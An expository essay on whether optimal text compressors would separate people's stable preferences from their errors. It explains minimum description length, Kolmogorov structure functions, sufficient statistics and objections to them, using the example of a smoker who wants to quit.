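# Whether compression-optimal predictors separate human values from noise in their data

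## What does it mean for a text predictor to separate values from noise?

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Developers train these models on very large amounts of human writing, which contains traces of both what people want and the mistakes they make. The question is whether the best possible predictor of all that text would separate the wants from the mistakes. If so, an AI system could learn what people want from a record in which they often fail to do it. The question belongs partly to information theory, because predicting text well and compressing it into few bits are very nearly the same task.

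### Prediction as compression

Samuel Morse gave "e", the most frequent letter in English, the shortest signal in his code, a single dot. Gallistel's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* uses this example to introduce Claude Shannon's theorem that in the most efficient code for a source, more probable items have shorter code words. An item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, 1/4 takes two, and 1/1,024 takes ten. Because multiplying probabilities adds their bits, the code length of a sentence is the sum of the code lengths of its tokens.

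Take the sentence "I want to quit smoking", with probabilities made up for the purpose:

| Token | Probability, given the words before it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1/16 | 4 |
| want | 1/32 | 5 |
| to | 1/2 | 1 |
| quit | 1/256 | 8 |
| smoking | 1/4 | 2 |
| Whole sentence | 1/1,048,576 | 20 |

A predictor that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens would need 16 bits for each token and 80 for the sentence. The 60-bit difference comes from regularities in English grammar and in what people try to quit.

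These code lengths are real file sizes, or close to it. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe the standard method, arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into pieces, one for each possible first token, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the piece for the token that occurred, divides that piece according to the probabilities for the second token, and repeats this until the text ends. For the sentence above, the last piece is 2⁻²⁰ wide, and it takes about 20 binary digits to specify a number inside it. A receiver with the same predictor can repeat the divisions and use that number to recover the sentence.

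Training lowers a model's log loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. This is also the average code length per token when the model is used to compress the text, so Delétang and colleagues describe language model training as having "a maximum-compression objective". The expected code length equals the entropy of the source (the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor with the true probabilities) plus a penalty for errors in the model's probabilities. Training can remove only the penalty, so the expected code length cannot fall below the entropy.

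Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that a predictor within δ bits of the entropy yields a compressor within δ + 2 bits. They also proved that a compressor within δ bits yields a predictor within δ bits, provided the compressor's code words keep the alphabetical order of its inputs. Without this condition, the equivalence fails if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. For some sources, an efficient compressor could then reach the entropy exactly while every efficient predictor fell far short. Arithmetic coding keeps the order, so prediction and compression are equivalent for language models. A *compression-optimal predictor* is one whose probabilities give the data the shortest achievable total code length.

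### Four ideas about description length

The figures in the table depend on a probability distribution, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't. It is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs a given object. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a row of 10,000 ones, which has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first 10,000 digits of π also have low complexity, even though they look disorderly. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, since fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

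The choice of programming language can change an object's complexity by only a limited amount. A Java program can run in LISP with a translator in front of it, so an object's complexity in LISP exceeds its complexity in Java by at most the length of the translator. The same holds in reverse. Theorists say that complexity is fixed "up to a constant" because the limit on the gap between two languages is the same for every object, however long. The constant matters little for a large body of data, but it can determine which of two explanations of nearly equal length is simpler.

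Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from the late 1970s, the best explanation of the data is the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. Gallistel shows what goes wrong if the bits for the model aren't counted. He drew 100 samples of ten numbers from an exponential distribution, a curve with one adjustable parameter, and fitted three kinds of curve to each sample. The Weibull distribution, which has two parameters, fitted better than the exponential in every sample, and the normal distribution did so in 98% of them, though neither had produced the numbers. Counting the bits for the model corrects this. They grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, while the bits for the data grow in proportion to it, so in the long run a richer model shortens the total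 description if and only if it captures real structure.

A description of this form is a *two-part code*. It gives a model first and then the remaining detail needed to recover the data. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. The first part can give the number of heads, in about 10 bits. The second identifies which of the possible sequences with 900 heads occurred, in about 464 bits. Together they take less than half the 1,000 bits needed to list every result. For a language model, the first part is enormous. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, or 1,408.9% when they counted the parameters at two bytes each. A model of that size shortens the total description only when there is far more text to compress.

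Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate the division with a table of astronomical observations. The first part of the code holds the laws of gravity and the settings of the observation, which they call meaningful information, and the second holds the measurement errors, which they call accidental information. Many ways of dividing the same data can give codes of nearly the same total length, and theorists study the choice between them with a curve called the structure function.

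MDL selects one model, whereas Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, averages the predictions of every program that fits the data so far. A program of l bits gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) write M(x) for the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x).

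Averaging the forecasts of several hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, can predict better than using the most likely hypothesis alone. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, where the first hypothesis has probability 2/3 and the second has probability 1/3. The more likely hypothesis puts the chance of heads at 1/3, but the right forecast is the weighted average, 4/9.

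Solomonoff induction is the usual stand-in for the best possible compressor. Its total code length exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program, no matter how long the data run. It is uncomputable, so Wan and Mei treat language models as approximations to it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, disputes the common description of its starting weights as "universal", arguing that any such weights express assumptions that have no absolute justification.

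### What human text reflects

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. Suppose a language model's training data includes several years of messages from such a person, Anna.

Anna wants to quit smoking. She wants this on Monday mornings and on holiday, and she still wants it after thinking it over. This is a *stable preference*, or value, which is something a person keeps wanting across situations and on reflection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses a related idea, which is to infer preferences from how people would act if they were more thoughtful and better informed, rather than directly from what they do.

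A *systematic error* is a departure from one's preferences that follows a pattern and so can be predicted. For example, Anna buys a pack of cigarettes at a kiosk on her walk home every Friday, and each time tells a friend that it is her last. Psychologists describe errors like hers with a compact formula called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by d days keeps only 1/(1 + d) of its value. A person who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, the same person switches and takes the $100. Anna reverses her preference in the same way when she resolves on Monday to quit and then buys a pack on Friday.

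Other systematic errors have nothing to do with temptation. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods.

A *random slip* is a departure from one's preferences that nothing in the situation predicts. One evening Anna types "smokign", or sends a message to the wrong friend. In practice, random slips are mixed in with predictable lapses and sincere wishes. For example, the text "just ths one, then I quit" contains a typo, a predictable lapse and a sincere wish to quit.

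### Three senses of "separate"

To ask whether a predictor separates Anna's wish from her errors is to ask one of three things:

1. Does the ideal description of her messages put her preferences in the model part and her errors in the noise part, the remaining detail?
2. Does the model part contain her preferences as a distinct component, whatever else it contains?
3. Can somebody find that component in a trained model and use it?

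Suppose someone builds an assistant on top of the predictor and lets it do Anna's shopping. If the assistant only imitates her, it will order cigarettes on Fridays.

If Anna's errors all fell in the noise part, the designers could discard that part and run the model part alone, which would reproduce her behaviour without the errors. Nobody would need to look inside the model or decide which of her actions were errors, because compression would already have separated them out.

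A distinct component for values would be useful even if the sorting failed. The model part might then contain both the Friday habit in full detail and a separate representation of the wish to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann frame this as splitting a model of a person into a planner, which turns wants into actions, and a reward function, which specifies the wants. Evans and colleagues show with a small example how the split can help. They gave a program the record of an imaginary diner who ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. Using a model without temptation, the program inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. With the researchers' own model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, it put the probability that the diner preferred the café at 0.59. An assistant with only the record of meals would have booked the doughnut shop. Without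 a distinct component for values, the predictor contains no representation of Anna's wish for an assistant to act on, however accurate its predictions are.

Even if the model has a component that represents Anna's wish, someone has to find it among seven billion unlabeled parameters before it can help her. The assistant will also meet cases that her messages never mention, such as whether to order nicotine pouches when the kiosk starts to sell them, and the component has to give answers there that Anna would stand by.

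### The hopeful argument

The case for optimism starts from the observation in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) that learning and compression both succeed by finding regularity, "a pattern that permits prediction". A two-part code uses bits to describe a pattern once, in the model, and saves bits every time the pattern recurs. It has to spell out, case by case, whatever fits no pattern.

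Values look like patterns of this kind. Anna's wish to quit smoking explains the appointment with her doctor, the nicotine patches, the apologies to her sister and the resolution every January, so stating the wish once allows hundreds of messages to be encoded in fewer bits. The same is true, on a larger scale, of wants that millions of people share. But people get the same thing wrong in different ways on different days, so knowing about a mistake in one message does little to shorten the description of the next. On this argument, the shortest description of human text would put what people want in its model part and their errors in the remainder, just as the astronomer's code puts the laws of gravity in one part and the measurement errors in the other.

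Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, considers text that contains both correct and incorrect answers to the same mathematical problems. One compact set of rules generates all the correct answers. Random wrong answers follow no rule, so a description has to store each one separately, which takes more bits. Krestnikov uses this reasoning to motivate experiments and does not treat it as an established account of how language models work.

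A looser form of the argument does not require errors to be irregular. Anna's values are among the causes of what she writes, and a predictor that forecasts her messages well enough has to track those causes somehow. A program that made no use of her wish to quit would have to list the consequences of that wish one by one, which would take much more space. Her wish would therefore appear in the model part because including it shortens the total description, and her Friday habit might appear there too. This supports the claim that the predictor has a distinct component for her values, but not that it cleanly separates values from errors, and someone would still have to find that component.

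## How does algorithmic statistics divide data into structure and noise?

The hopeful argument depends on the shortest description of a text having a model part and a noise part, with a definite boundary between them. Algorithmic statistics, a branch of information theory, studies where such a boundary lies. It began in 1974, when the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed rebuilding statistics without probabilities, using only finite sets and the lengths of programs. He gave two talks on the idea and left an abstract of a few lines. The information theorist Thomas Cover later recalled "many long hours trying to understand the motivation". *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, by Vereshchagin and Vitányi, gave the fullest early analysis some thirty years after the talks.

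### Models as sets

In Kolmogorov's proposal, the data are a single string of bits, x, and a model of x is any finite set A of strings that contains x. If x has 1,000 bits, exactly 100 of which are ones, its models include the set of all 1,000-bit strings, the set of all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones, and {x}, the set containing only x. Choosing A as the model amounts to hypothesizing that x was picked at random from A.

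Statisticians normally use probability distributions instead of sets, but Kolmogorov pointed out that this makes almost no difference. For any computable distribution, the set of all strings at least about as probable as x is about as simple as the distribution itself. Picking x out of that set takes about as many bits as encoding x using the distribution.

Write C(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x, C(A) for the length of the shortest program that lists the members of A and then stops, and |A| for the number of members. A two-part code for x consists of the program for A followed by the position of x in the list, its index, which takes log|A| bits (with logarithms to base 2). The two parts together are a description of x, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest one:

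C(A) + log|A| ≥ C(x), apart from a small error term.

A large set usually has a short program but needs a long index, and a small set usually has a long program but needs a short index. The *structure function* gives the best available trade-off. For each number of bits i, it is the length of the shortest index that a model of complexity at most i allows:

hₓ(i) = min log|A|, over all sets A that contain x and have C(A) ≤ i.

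The program for A must stop once it has listed every member. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, explain the problem with also allowing programs that keep adding members and never signal that the list is complete. A very short program of that kind can generate all the strings of complexity at most k. This set would be a simple, well-fitting model for every string of complexity k, so no string would have any structure beyond its complexity.

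### A thousand coin flips

Another bent-coin example has 100 heads in 1,000 flips, in no particular order. The index still takes about 464 bits, but the model "length 1,000 with 100 heads" takes about 20, ten for each number, because it now includes the number of flips as well. Few such sequences have a description much shorter than the total of 484 bits, so C(x) is about 484.

Other models of the same sequence divide the bits differently. The figures below leave out small fixed overheads.

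| Set of sequences | Bits for the model | Bits for the index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences of 1,000 flips | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Those with at most 125 heads | 13 | 539 | 552 |
| Those with exactly 100 heads | 20 | 464 | 484 |
| One of 2²⁰⁰ equal portions of the set with 100 heads | 220 | 264 | 484 |
| The sequence itself, {x} | 484 | 0 | 484 |

A graph of the structure function has the bits allowed for the model on the horizontal axis and the bits for the index on the vertical axis. The curve starts at about ten bits, because no shorter program lists a set containing x. Its height there is 1,000 bits, and it drops to 464 by the time the model has 20 bits. It then falls by one bit for each bit added to the model, reaching zero when the model has 484 bits.

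That straight stretch lies on the *sufficiency line*, the diagonal on which the two parts add up to C(x). A model on the line, with C(A) + log|A| ≈ C(x), is a *sufficient statistic*. The name comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1922 called a summary "sufficient" if it keeps all the relevant information in a sample. The *minimal sufficient statistic* is the least complex model on the line, at the point where the curve first meets it. For the coin, this is the set of sequences with exactly 100 heads, which gives 20 bits of structure and 464 bits of noise. The structure includes the proportion of heads, so the noise specifies only which flips came up heads.

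Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate the use of such a division with a picture of rain. If the channel is too narrow for the whole picture, the sender can transmit only that it shows rain, and the receiver can place the drops at random. The new picture differs from the original in every drop but serves the same purpose. Similarly, picking at random from the coin's minimal statistic gives a new sequence with 100 heads in different places.

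### Typical members and the best fit

A model can contain x and still explain it badly. The sequence of 100 heads followed by 900 tails belongs to the set with 100 heads, but it is a very odd member, and somebody who already has the set can single it out in a few bits. The *randomness deficiency* of x in A measures this oddness:

δ(x|A) = log|A| − C(x|A),

where C(x|A) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it has A as input. The deficiency of the orderly sequence is nearly the full 464 bits, while that of a typical sequence with 100 heads is close to zero. At most about one member in 2ᵐ has a deficiency above m, so a deficiency of 30 bits means that a random pick from A would produce a string this odd about once in a billion times. When the deficiency is near zero, x has every simple property that nearly all members of A share, and the model leaves no simple feature of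 x unexplained.

Ideally, one would choose the model with the lowest deficiency, but no algorithm can compute the deficiency. No algorithm can even produce estimates that steadily approach the lowest deficiency at a given complexity from above or from below. The total length of the two-part code is easier to work with, because a search through all programs finds shorter and shorter totals and eventually reaches the minimum, although there is no way to tell when it has.

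Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that minimising the total length also takes care of the deficiency. Among all models of complexity at most i, one that gives the shortest two-part code also has the lowest deficiency possible at that level, up to an error that grows only with the logarithm of the length of x. That lowest deficiency is

hₓ(i) + i − C(x),

which is the height of the curve above the sufficiency line. With a limit of ten bits, for example, the best model of the coin sequence is the set of all sequences of 1,000 flips. The curve is then 1,000 + 10 − 484 = 526 bits above the line, and 526 bits is also the deficiency of the sequence in that set.

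This guarantee holds for every individual string, whereas most guarantees in statistics hold with high probability. It also doesn't assume, as many do, that the process behind the data is among the candidate models. The guarantee still holds if one minimises the index alone under the same limit, which corresponds to the standard method of maximum likelihood.

Vereshchagin and Shen imagine several scientists competing to explain the same data. None of them can prove that a proposed model has a low deficiency, even when it does. But they can all add the length of each proposal to the length of its index, and the theorem justifies choosing the proposal with the smallest sum.

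Half of the proof is easy, because the deficiency can never exceed the number of bits by which the two-part code is longer than C(x). The reverse inequality fails for some individual models. For example, if x is a random 1,000-bit string and A is the set of all 1,000-bit strings except another random string, y, then x is a typical member of A. But the program for A needs about 1,000 bits to identify y, which makes the two-part code about 1,000 bits longer than C(x).

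The harder half of the proof shows that a better model always exists in such cases. Suppose A contains k bits of information that are independent of x. Then there must be about 2ᵏ models of the same complexity and size that also contain x. If there were only a few, a short program could find A from x by searching through them, and the k bits would not be independent of x. Vereshchagin and Shen show that any string with so many models also has one that is k bits simpler and no larger. In the example, that model is the set of all 1,000-bit strings.

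The logarithmic error matters for small examples. For 1,000 flips, it is as large as the 20-bit model, so the coin only illustrates the theorem. For a gigabyte of text, which has 8 billion bits, the logarithm is about 33 bits, and an error of a small multiple of that makes no practical difference.

### From sets to predictors

Vereshchagin and Vitányi showed that the structure function describes predictors, such as language models, as well as sets of strings. Any set A can be turned into a predictor. For coin flips, the predictor's probability of heads on the next flip is the fraction of sequences with heads at that position, among the members of A that begin with the flips seen so far. For example, suppose A is the set of 1,000-flip sequences with 100 heads. If the first 400 flips contain 40 heads, the remaining 600 must contain 60, so the probability of heads on the next flip is 1/10. Over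 the whole sequence, the log losses add up to exactly log|A|, which is about 464 bits here.

A predictor can also be converted into a model. If its total log loss on x is m bits, the model is the set of all strings of the same length as x on which the predictor's loss is at most m. Each of these strings has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵐ, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the set contains at most 2ᵐ strings. The index of x in the set therefore takes at most m bits.

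Therefore, hₓ(i) is also the lowest total log loss that any predictor of complexity at most i can achieve on x, again up to a logarithmic error. If x is a large body of text, the curve shows how well a predictor of limited complexity can predict that text, for each limit i.

### Which curves can occur

The curve cannot start higher than the length of x, because the set of all strings of that length is always available. It must reach zero at C(x), where {x} becomes available. It must also fall by at least one bit for every bit added to the model, since one extra bit can specify which half of a set contains x.

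Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that these are essentially the only limits. Any curve that respects them and is simple to describe is the curve of some string, up to a logarithmic error. To construct the string, one lists all the sets that would push the curve too low and takes the first string that belongs to none of them.

Two strings of the same length and complexity can therefore have very different curves. The coin sequence's curve drops to the sufficiency line almost at once. Another string's curve can fall as slowly as possible and reach the line only at the very end. Such a string has no good model much simpler than itself, so nearly all of its information counts as structure.

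Kolmogorov already drew this distinction in his abstract. A string with no short description is random in a negative sense, but he reserved the positive sense, "probabilistically random", for strings like the coin sequence, whose curve drops early and then follows the diagonal. For some other strings, the curve leaves the line so gradually that the minimal statistic has no clear location.

In the 1970s, Leonid Levin, who worked with Kolmogorov on these questions, proved a less precise version of the result on shapes, but he never published it because he did not believe that the strange strings could exist in the world. Vereshchagin and Shen report a theorem that supports his view. If a program uses random bits to produce a string, the probability that the string lacks a model with both complexity and deficiency below *a* bits is at most about 2⁻ᵃ. If human text came from a process of this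 kind, a long enough text would almost certainly have a good model much simpler than the text itself.

### What happens to independent noise

Suppose the data consist of a structured string with pure noise added. The hopeful argument needs the noise to end up in the index, and Vereshchagin (2010) proved in *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistics* that it does. Let x be a string y followed by m further bits that are random relative to y, meaning that the shortest program that produces them from y is about m bits long. The structure function of x is then the structure function of y shifted up by m, with a straight descent along the sufficiency line added at the end.

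For example, if we add 300 flips of a fair coin to the 1,000 flips of the bent one, the curve drops to 764 bits instead of 464, and it reaches zero at 784 bits. The minimal statistic still takes about 20 bits, plus a few to state the number of fair flips, so all 300 bits of noise go into the index.

The new curve can be no higher than this, because any model of y can be turned into a model of x by pairing each of its members with every string of m bits. The new set is hardly more complex than the old one, and it has 2ᵐ times as many members, so its index is m bits longer. It is harder to rule out a model that gets a shorter index by mixing the noise with the structure. Vereshchagin does this by showing that any model of x yields a model of y that is no more complex and has an index m bits shorter.

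The noise can also be spread through the string by any simple rule, rather than coming at the end. Vereshchagin and Vitányi showed that a simple reversible rearrangement of the data leaves the curve almost unchanged.

The theorem requires the added bits to be random relative to y. If they repeat a passage of y, or follow from y by some rule, a short program can supply them, and that program becomes part of the structure. Anna's "smokign" goes into the index if nothing else in her messages helps to predict it, but the theorem does not guarantee this for errors that follow a pattern.

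### What the total length leaves open

Three of the models in the table each have a total of 484 bits, so they compress the data equally well, and all three are sufficient statistics. One specifies only the number of heads, another also specifies 200 bits of accidental detail, and {x} specifies the entire sequence.

Vereshchagin and Shen describe a procedure that moves bits from the index to the model for any data. They list the members of a model, cut the list into 2ˢ equal portions, and take the portion that contains x as the new model. The new model takes about s more bits to describe, and the index is s bits shorter, so the total hardly changes. Repeating this eventually leads to {x}, which is a sufficient statistic for every string x. Moving bits from the model to the index is not always possible without making the total longer. This is a reason to prefer the simplest sufficient statistic,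 since the more complex ones can be made from it.

But optimal compression does not supply that preference. A compressor that stored all 1,000 flips in its model part would compress the data as well as one that stored only the number of heads there. Grünwald and Vitányi likewise note that the idealised form of MDL, which minimises only the total length, can select a sufficient statistic that isn't minimal. They call the minimal statistic a refinement of idealised MDL.

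Minimising the index alone can be worse still. If the model is limited to 300 bits, the shortest index for the coin sequence comes from a model that uses all 300, about 280 of which describe accidents. The best-fit theorem still applies, because the sequence is a typical member of this set too. A good fit guarantees that the model has captured all the structure, but the model may also contain noise.

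Bits can also move the other way, from the model into the noise part. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi considers a set of possible models that includes a universal machine, which can run any program. The machine's description has a fixed length, whatever the data, and its input can be the shortest program for x. The total is then as short as possible, but the model part contains no information about x. For the coin sequence, even the number of heads would be in the part meant for noise.

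Vitányi prevents this by admitting only models that produce an output for every input. A universal machine is excluded because some of its programs run forever. When the models are sets, requiring the program to list all the members and then stop serves a similar purpose. Theorists impose both restrictions to get a meaningful division.

People might want to divide the same data in different ways. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, give the example of a painting, where the relevant information could be the scene, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on the viewer's interest. Audio engineers make such a choice when they design a format that discards frequencies people cannot hear. The minimal sufficient statistic replaces these choices with a mathematical rule that does not depend on what the regularities in the data mean to anyone.

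Solomonoff induction doesn't explicitly divide data into structure and noise, because it never selects one program as the model. A much simpler example is a predictor that starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After k heads in n flips, it assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip (Laplace's rule of succession).

On the bent coin's 1,000 flips, this predictor gives a total code length of about 474 bits, the same as the two-part code when the number of flips is known. The two-part code uses 10 of those bits to state the number of heads. The predictor instead learns the bias gradually, and the extra bits this takes come mostly from poor early forecasts, when it still gives heads a probability near 1/2. By the end that probability is 101/1,002, or about 10%, so the predictor has clearly learned the regularity. But its code contains no boundary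 between the bits due to the regularity and the bits due to the accidents, so that boundary has to be worked out separately.

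## When is the line between structure and noise not well defined?

The bent coin's curve meets the sufficiency line at a sharp corner, which separates structure from noise. The hopeful argument depends on human text having a similar corner, with what people want on the structure side. But some strings have no sharp corner, and even when a string has one, the model at that corner can contain material unrelated to the data. A broader objection is that the minimal sufficient statistic may contain almost nothing for any text people have actually written.

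### Curves without a corner

A sufficient statistic gives a two-part code "about as short as" the shortest description, so the definition needs a tolerance, ε, for how many extra bits to allow. For the coin, the choice hardly matters. Vereshchagin proved that for some strings it matters enormously. His example is a string of length 2k and complexity k whose curve leaves the sufficiency line at a very small angle, set by a number α. The simplest model within the tolerance then takes about k − εk/α bits. If k is a million and α is a thousand, the figures are as follows, leaving out logarithmic terms:

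| Tolerance in bits | Tolerance as a share of C(x) | Bits in the simplest model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 900,000 |
| 500 | 0.05% | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 0 |

Each extra bit of tolerance moves a thousand bits from structure to noise, and nothing in the data favours one tolerance over another.

Human text might behave like this, because its regularities vary widely in how many bits they save. In a large corpus, the rules of grammar save far more bits than it takes to describe them. But a joke that Anna repeats four times to one friend might take 30 bits to describe and save 31. The joke counts as structure if the tolerance is zero, but it can count as noise if the tolerance is one bit. If a corpus contains millions of regularities that save barely more bits than they take to describe, the amount of structure in it depends heavily on the arbitrary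 choice of tolerance.

### Two minimal models of one string

Vereshchagin also found a string whose curve has a clear corner, with two very different models at that corner. The string x consists of a string y, which has 2k bits and complexity k, followed by k random bits. Removing the noise from x should leave y. One minimal sufficient statistic, A, does this because it is the set of all strings that begin with y and continue with any k bits. Another, B, contains all the members of A plus every string of the same length whose complexity is below k.

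There are fewer than 2ᵏ of these additional strings, so the index grows by at most one bit. The model does not grow noticeably either, because y is an unusual string. Anyone who knows how many programs shorter than k bits eventually halt can compute both y and the additional strings, and that number takes only k bits to write down.

A and B therefore have the same complexity and nearly the same size, but their structure functions differ. Removing noise from a string should shift its structure function without changing the shape, and A meets this condition while B does not. For instance, y belongs to a set of about 2¹·⁵ᵏ strings that takes only k/2 bits to describe, whereas every set of that size containing B takes about k bits. A minimal model is therefore not always a denoised version of the data. Two researchers could find minimal models of the same corpus with the same code lengths, and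 one model could be full of material unrelated to anything in the text.

Vereshchagin's remedy is a stricter definition. A short program can compute any sufficient statistic from x, but on other inputs that program may run forever. He calls a model *strongly sufficient* if it can be computed from x by a short program that halts on every input (a total program). He proved that every strongly sufficient statistic has the structure function that a denoised version should have. Georgij Chelnokov proved that a short program can compute a minimal sufficient statistic from any strongly sufficient one that is no larger.

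The remedy does not work for every string. Vereshchagin and Shen describe "strange" strings, which have good models, but whose only good strong model is the trivial one, {x}. They also prove that some sets consist almost entirely of strange strings.

### Strings with no simple model

Theorists call a string *stochastic* if it is a typical member of some simple set, as the coin sequence is, and *non-stochastic* if it has no good simple model. At least one million-bit string has a randomness deficiency above 300,000 bits in every model simpler than 300,000 bits. If human text were like this, even people's slips would mostly count as structure.

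The theorem on random processes in the previous section makes non-stochastic strings unlikely, and *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2015) explains why. A non-stochastic string contains a lot of information about which programs halt, and a random process has only a tiny chance of producing much information about any fixed string. But the paper's guarantee allows the model to be about as complex as the process. The process behind human text includes the people who wrote it, with their memories and habits, so the simplest good model of that text could still be very large.

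### Finding the boundary

Even when the boundary exists, no algorithm can find it for every string. Suppose an algorithm receives an n-bit string x and also C(x), which is itself uncomputable. It must output a model complexity between the point where the best two-part code comes within n/10 bits of C(x) and the point where the excess is negligible. Vereshchagin and Shen report that no algorithm can do this for every x, even with an extra margin of n/10 on each side. For a gigabyte of text, that margin is 800 million bits.

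Proving how much structure a string contains is no easier than computing it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, any formal system has a limit on how much structure it can prove a particular string contains. That limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

A researcher who compresses a corpus can show that it contains certain regularities, but not that the remainder is noise. Future scientists might find a pattern in coin-toss records that everyone now regards as random. Anna's typing errors might turn out to depend on how tired she is, and bits that had counted as noise would then count as structure.

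Simplicity also depends on the choice of programming language. Muhlstein (2020) proved in *The Relativity of Induction* that, for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, any ranking of the hypotheses by simplicity holds in some universal language. Languages that give unwanted rankings cannot be excluded neutrally, because every language is the simplest by its own measure.

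The languages in this proof can be highly contrived, with the preferred hypothesis built into their definitions. The choice between ordinary programming languages matters only in close cases, such as the 30-bit joke that saves 31 bits. It can have a much larger effect when the curve has no corner. In the million-bit example, changing the relative code lengths by 500 bits could move half of the string's information across the boundary.

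### Epstein's objection

Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, argues that the unrestricted structure function has the same uninformative shape for almost all data from the physical world. His argument starts from a theorem of Gács, Tromp and Vitányi about the halting sequence, an infinite string of bits that records which programs eventually stop. The sequence's information about a data string x is the number of bits by which knowing the sequence would shorten the shortest description of x. The theorem implies that the minimal sufficient statistic of x has complexity at most this number of bits, up to logarithmic terms.

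The other premise is Levin's *Independence Postulate*. If an n-bit mathematical statement defines one sequence, and k bits of directions can locate another in the physical world, the two share at most about k + n bits of information. A short statement defines the halting sequence, and a web address can locate a corpus, so the corpus can contain very little information about halting. Its minimal sufficient statistic must then be tiny. For a gigabyte of text, it would be perhaps a few hundred bits, far too few to encode a grammar of English or an account of what anybody wants.

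There is a general recipe for making a sufficient model this small. Let k be the complexity of the text, and list all the strings of complexity at most k in the order in which a search through programs finds them. No short program can list them all and then stop, because it would have to contain the number of strings, but a short program can stop early. Suppose there were 13 strings. In binary, 13 is 1101, or 8 + 4 + 1, so the list can be cut into groups of eight, four and one. A program that contains only the first digit can list the group of eight and stop, and one that contains the first two can list the group of four. For a realistic k the list is far longer, but the first ten digits are still enough to cover all but about one string in 500. Only strings with a lot of information about which programs halt come so late that their group takes many digits to specify.

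The group that contains the corpus is a sufficient statistic, but it identifies the corpus only as a string of complexity at most k that appears early in the search. Everything specific to the text, from its grammar to Anna's wish to quit smoking, is in the index. The rule that a model's program must halt excludes the complete list of simple strings, but not these large portions of it.

Epstein applies to classes of models Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific theory must be able to fail. A tropical storm and snowfall in New York within the same hour would contradict meteorology, whereas nothing would contradict astrology. A class of models that quickly reaches the shortest possible description for every physical string is like astrology, because no data could count against it. Markov chains, which predict each symbol from a fixed number of preceding ones, can fail. For example, a short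 program can generate a sequence in which every block of digits is equally common, but a Markov chain would encode that sequence as if it were random, with a code far longer than the program. Epstein concludes that a two-part code can separate a model from noise only with "substantial limitations" on the models and their encodings.

The Independence Postulate is an assumption about the world, but theorems about computation support it. A computable process can increase a string's information about which programs halt by at most the length of its program. Adding random bits has only about a 2⁻ᵐ chance of providing m more bits of that information.

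Vereshchagin and Shen had largely conceded the point nine years before Epstein's paper. They observed that these list-based models contain information only about how many programs halt, which is the same for all data. They called this a "philosophical collision between our goals and our achievements". As possible solutions, they consider requiring total programs, as Vereshchagin's definition does, or restricting the models, as Epstein also recommends.

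### Restricting the models

One restricted class consists of Hamming balls, which are sets of all strings that differ from a central string in at most a given number of places. They are suitable models for a message that has passed through a noisy channel. Vereshchagin and Shen report that for this class and others like it, the shortest two-part code still gives the best fit, though the proof is harder.

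Epstein sees an obstacle to showing that restricted classes can have curves of every shape. The known proofs use the halting sequence to construct their strings, so those strings should not occur in nature either. He allows that a proof covering a large number of strings could avoid this problem. Vereshchagin and Shen's example of error-correcting codes seems to avoid it for one kind of curve. Code words are far enough apart that a receiver can correct a limited number of errors, so any string close to a code word is about as complex as the word. A typical code word therefore has no simpler model among the small balls around it, and its curve is far from the uninformative shape. Anyone can produce such a word by encoding a random message.

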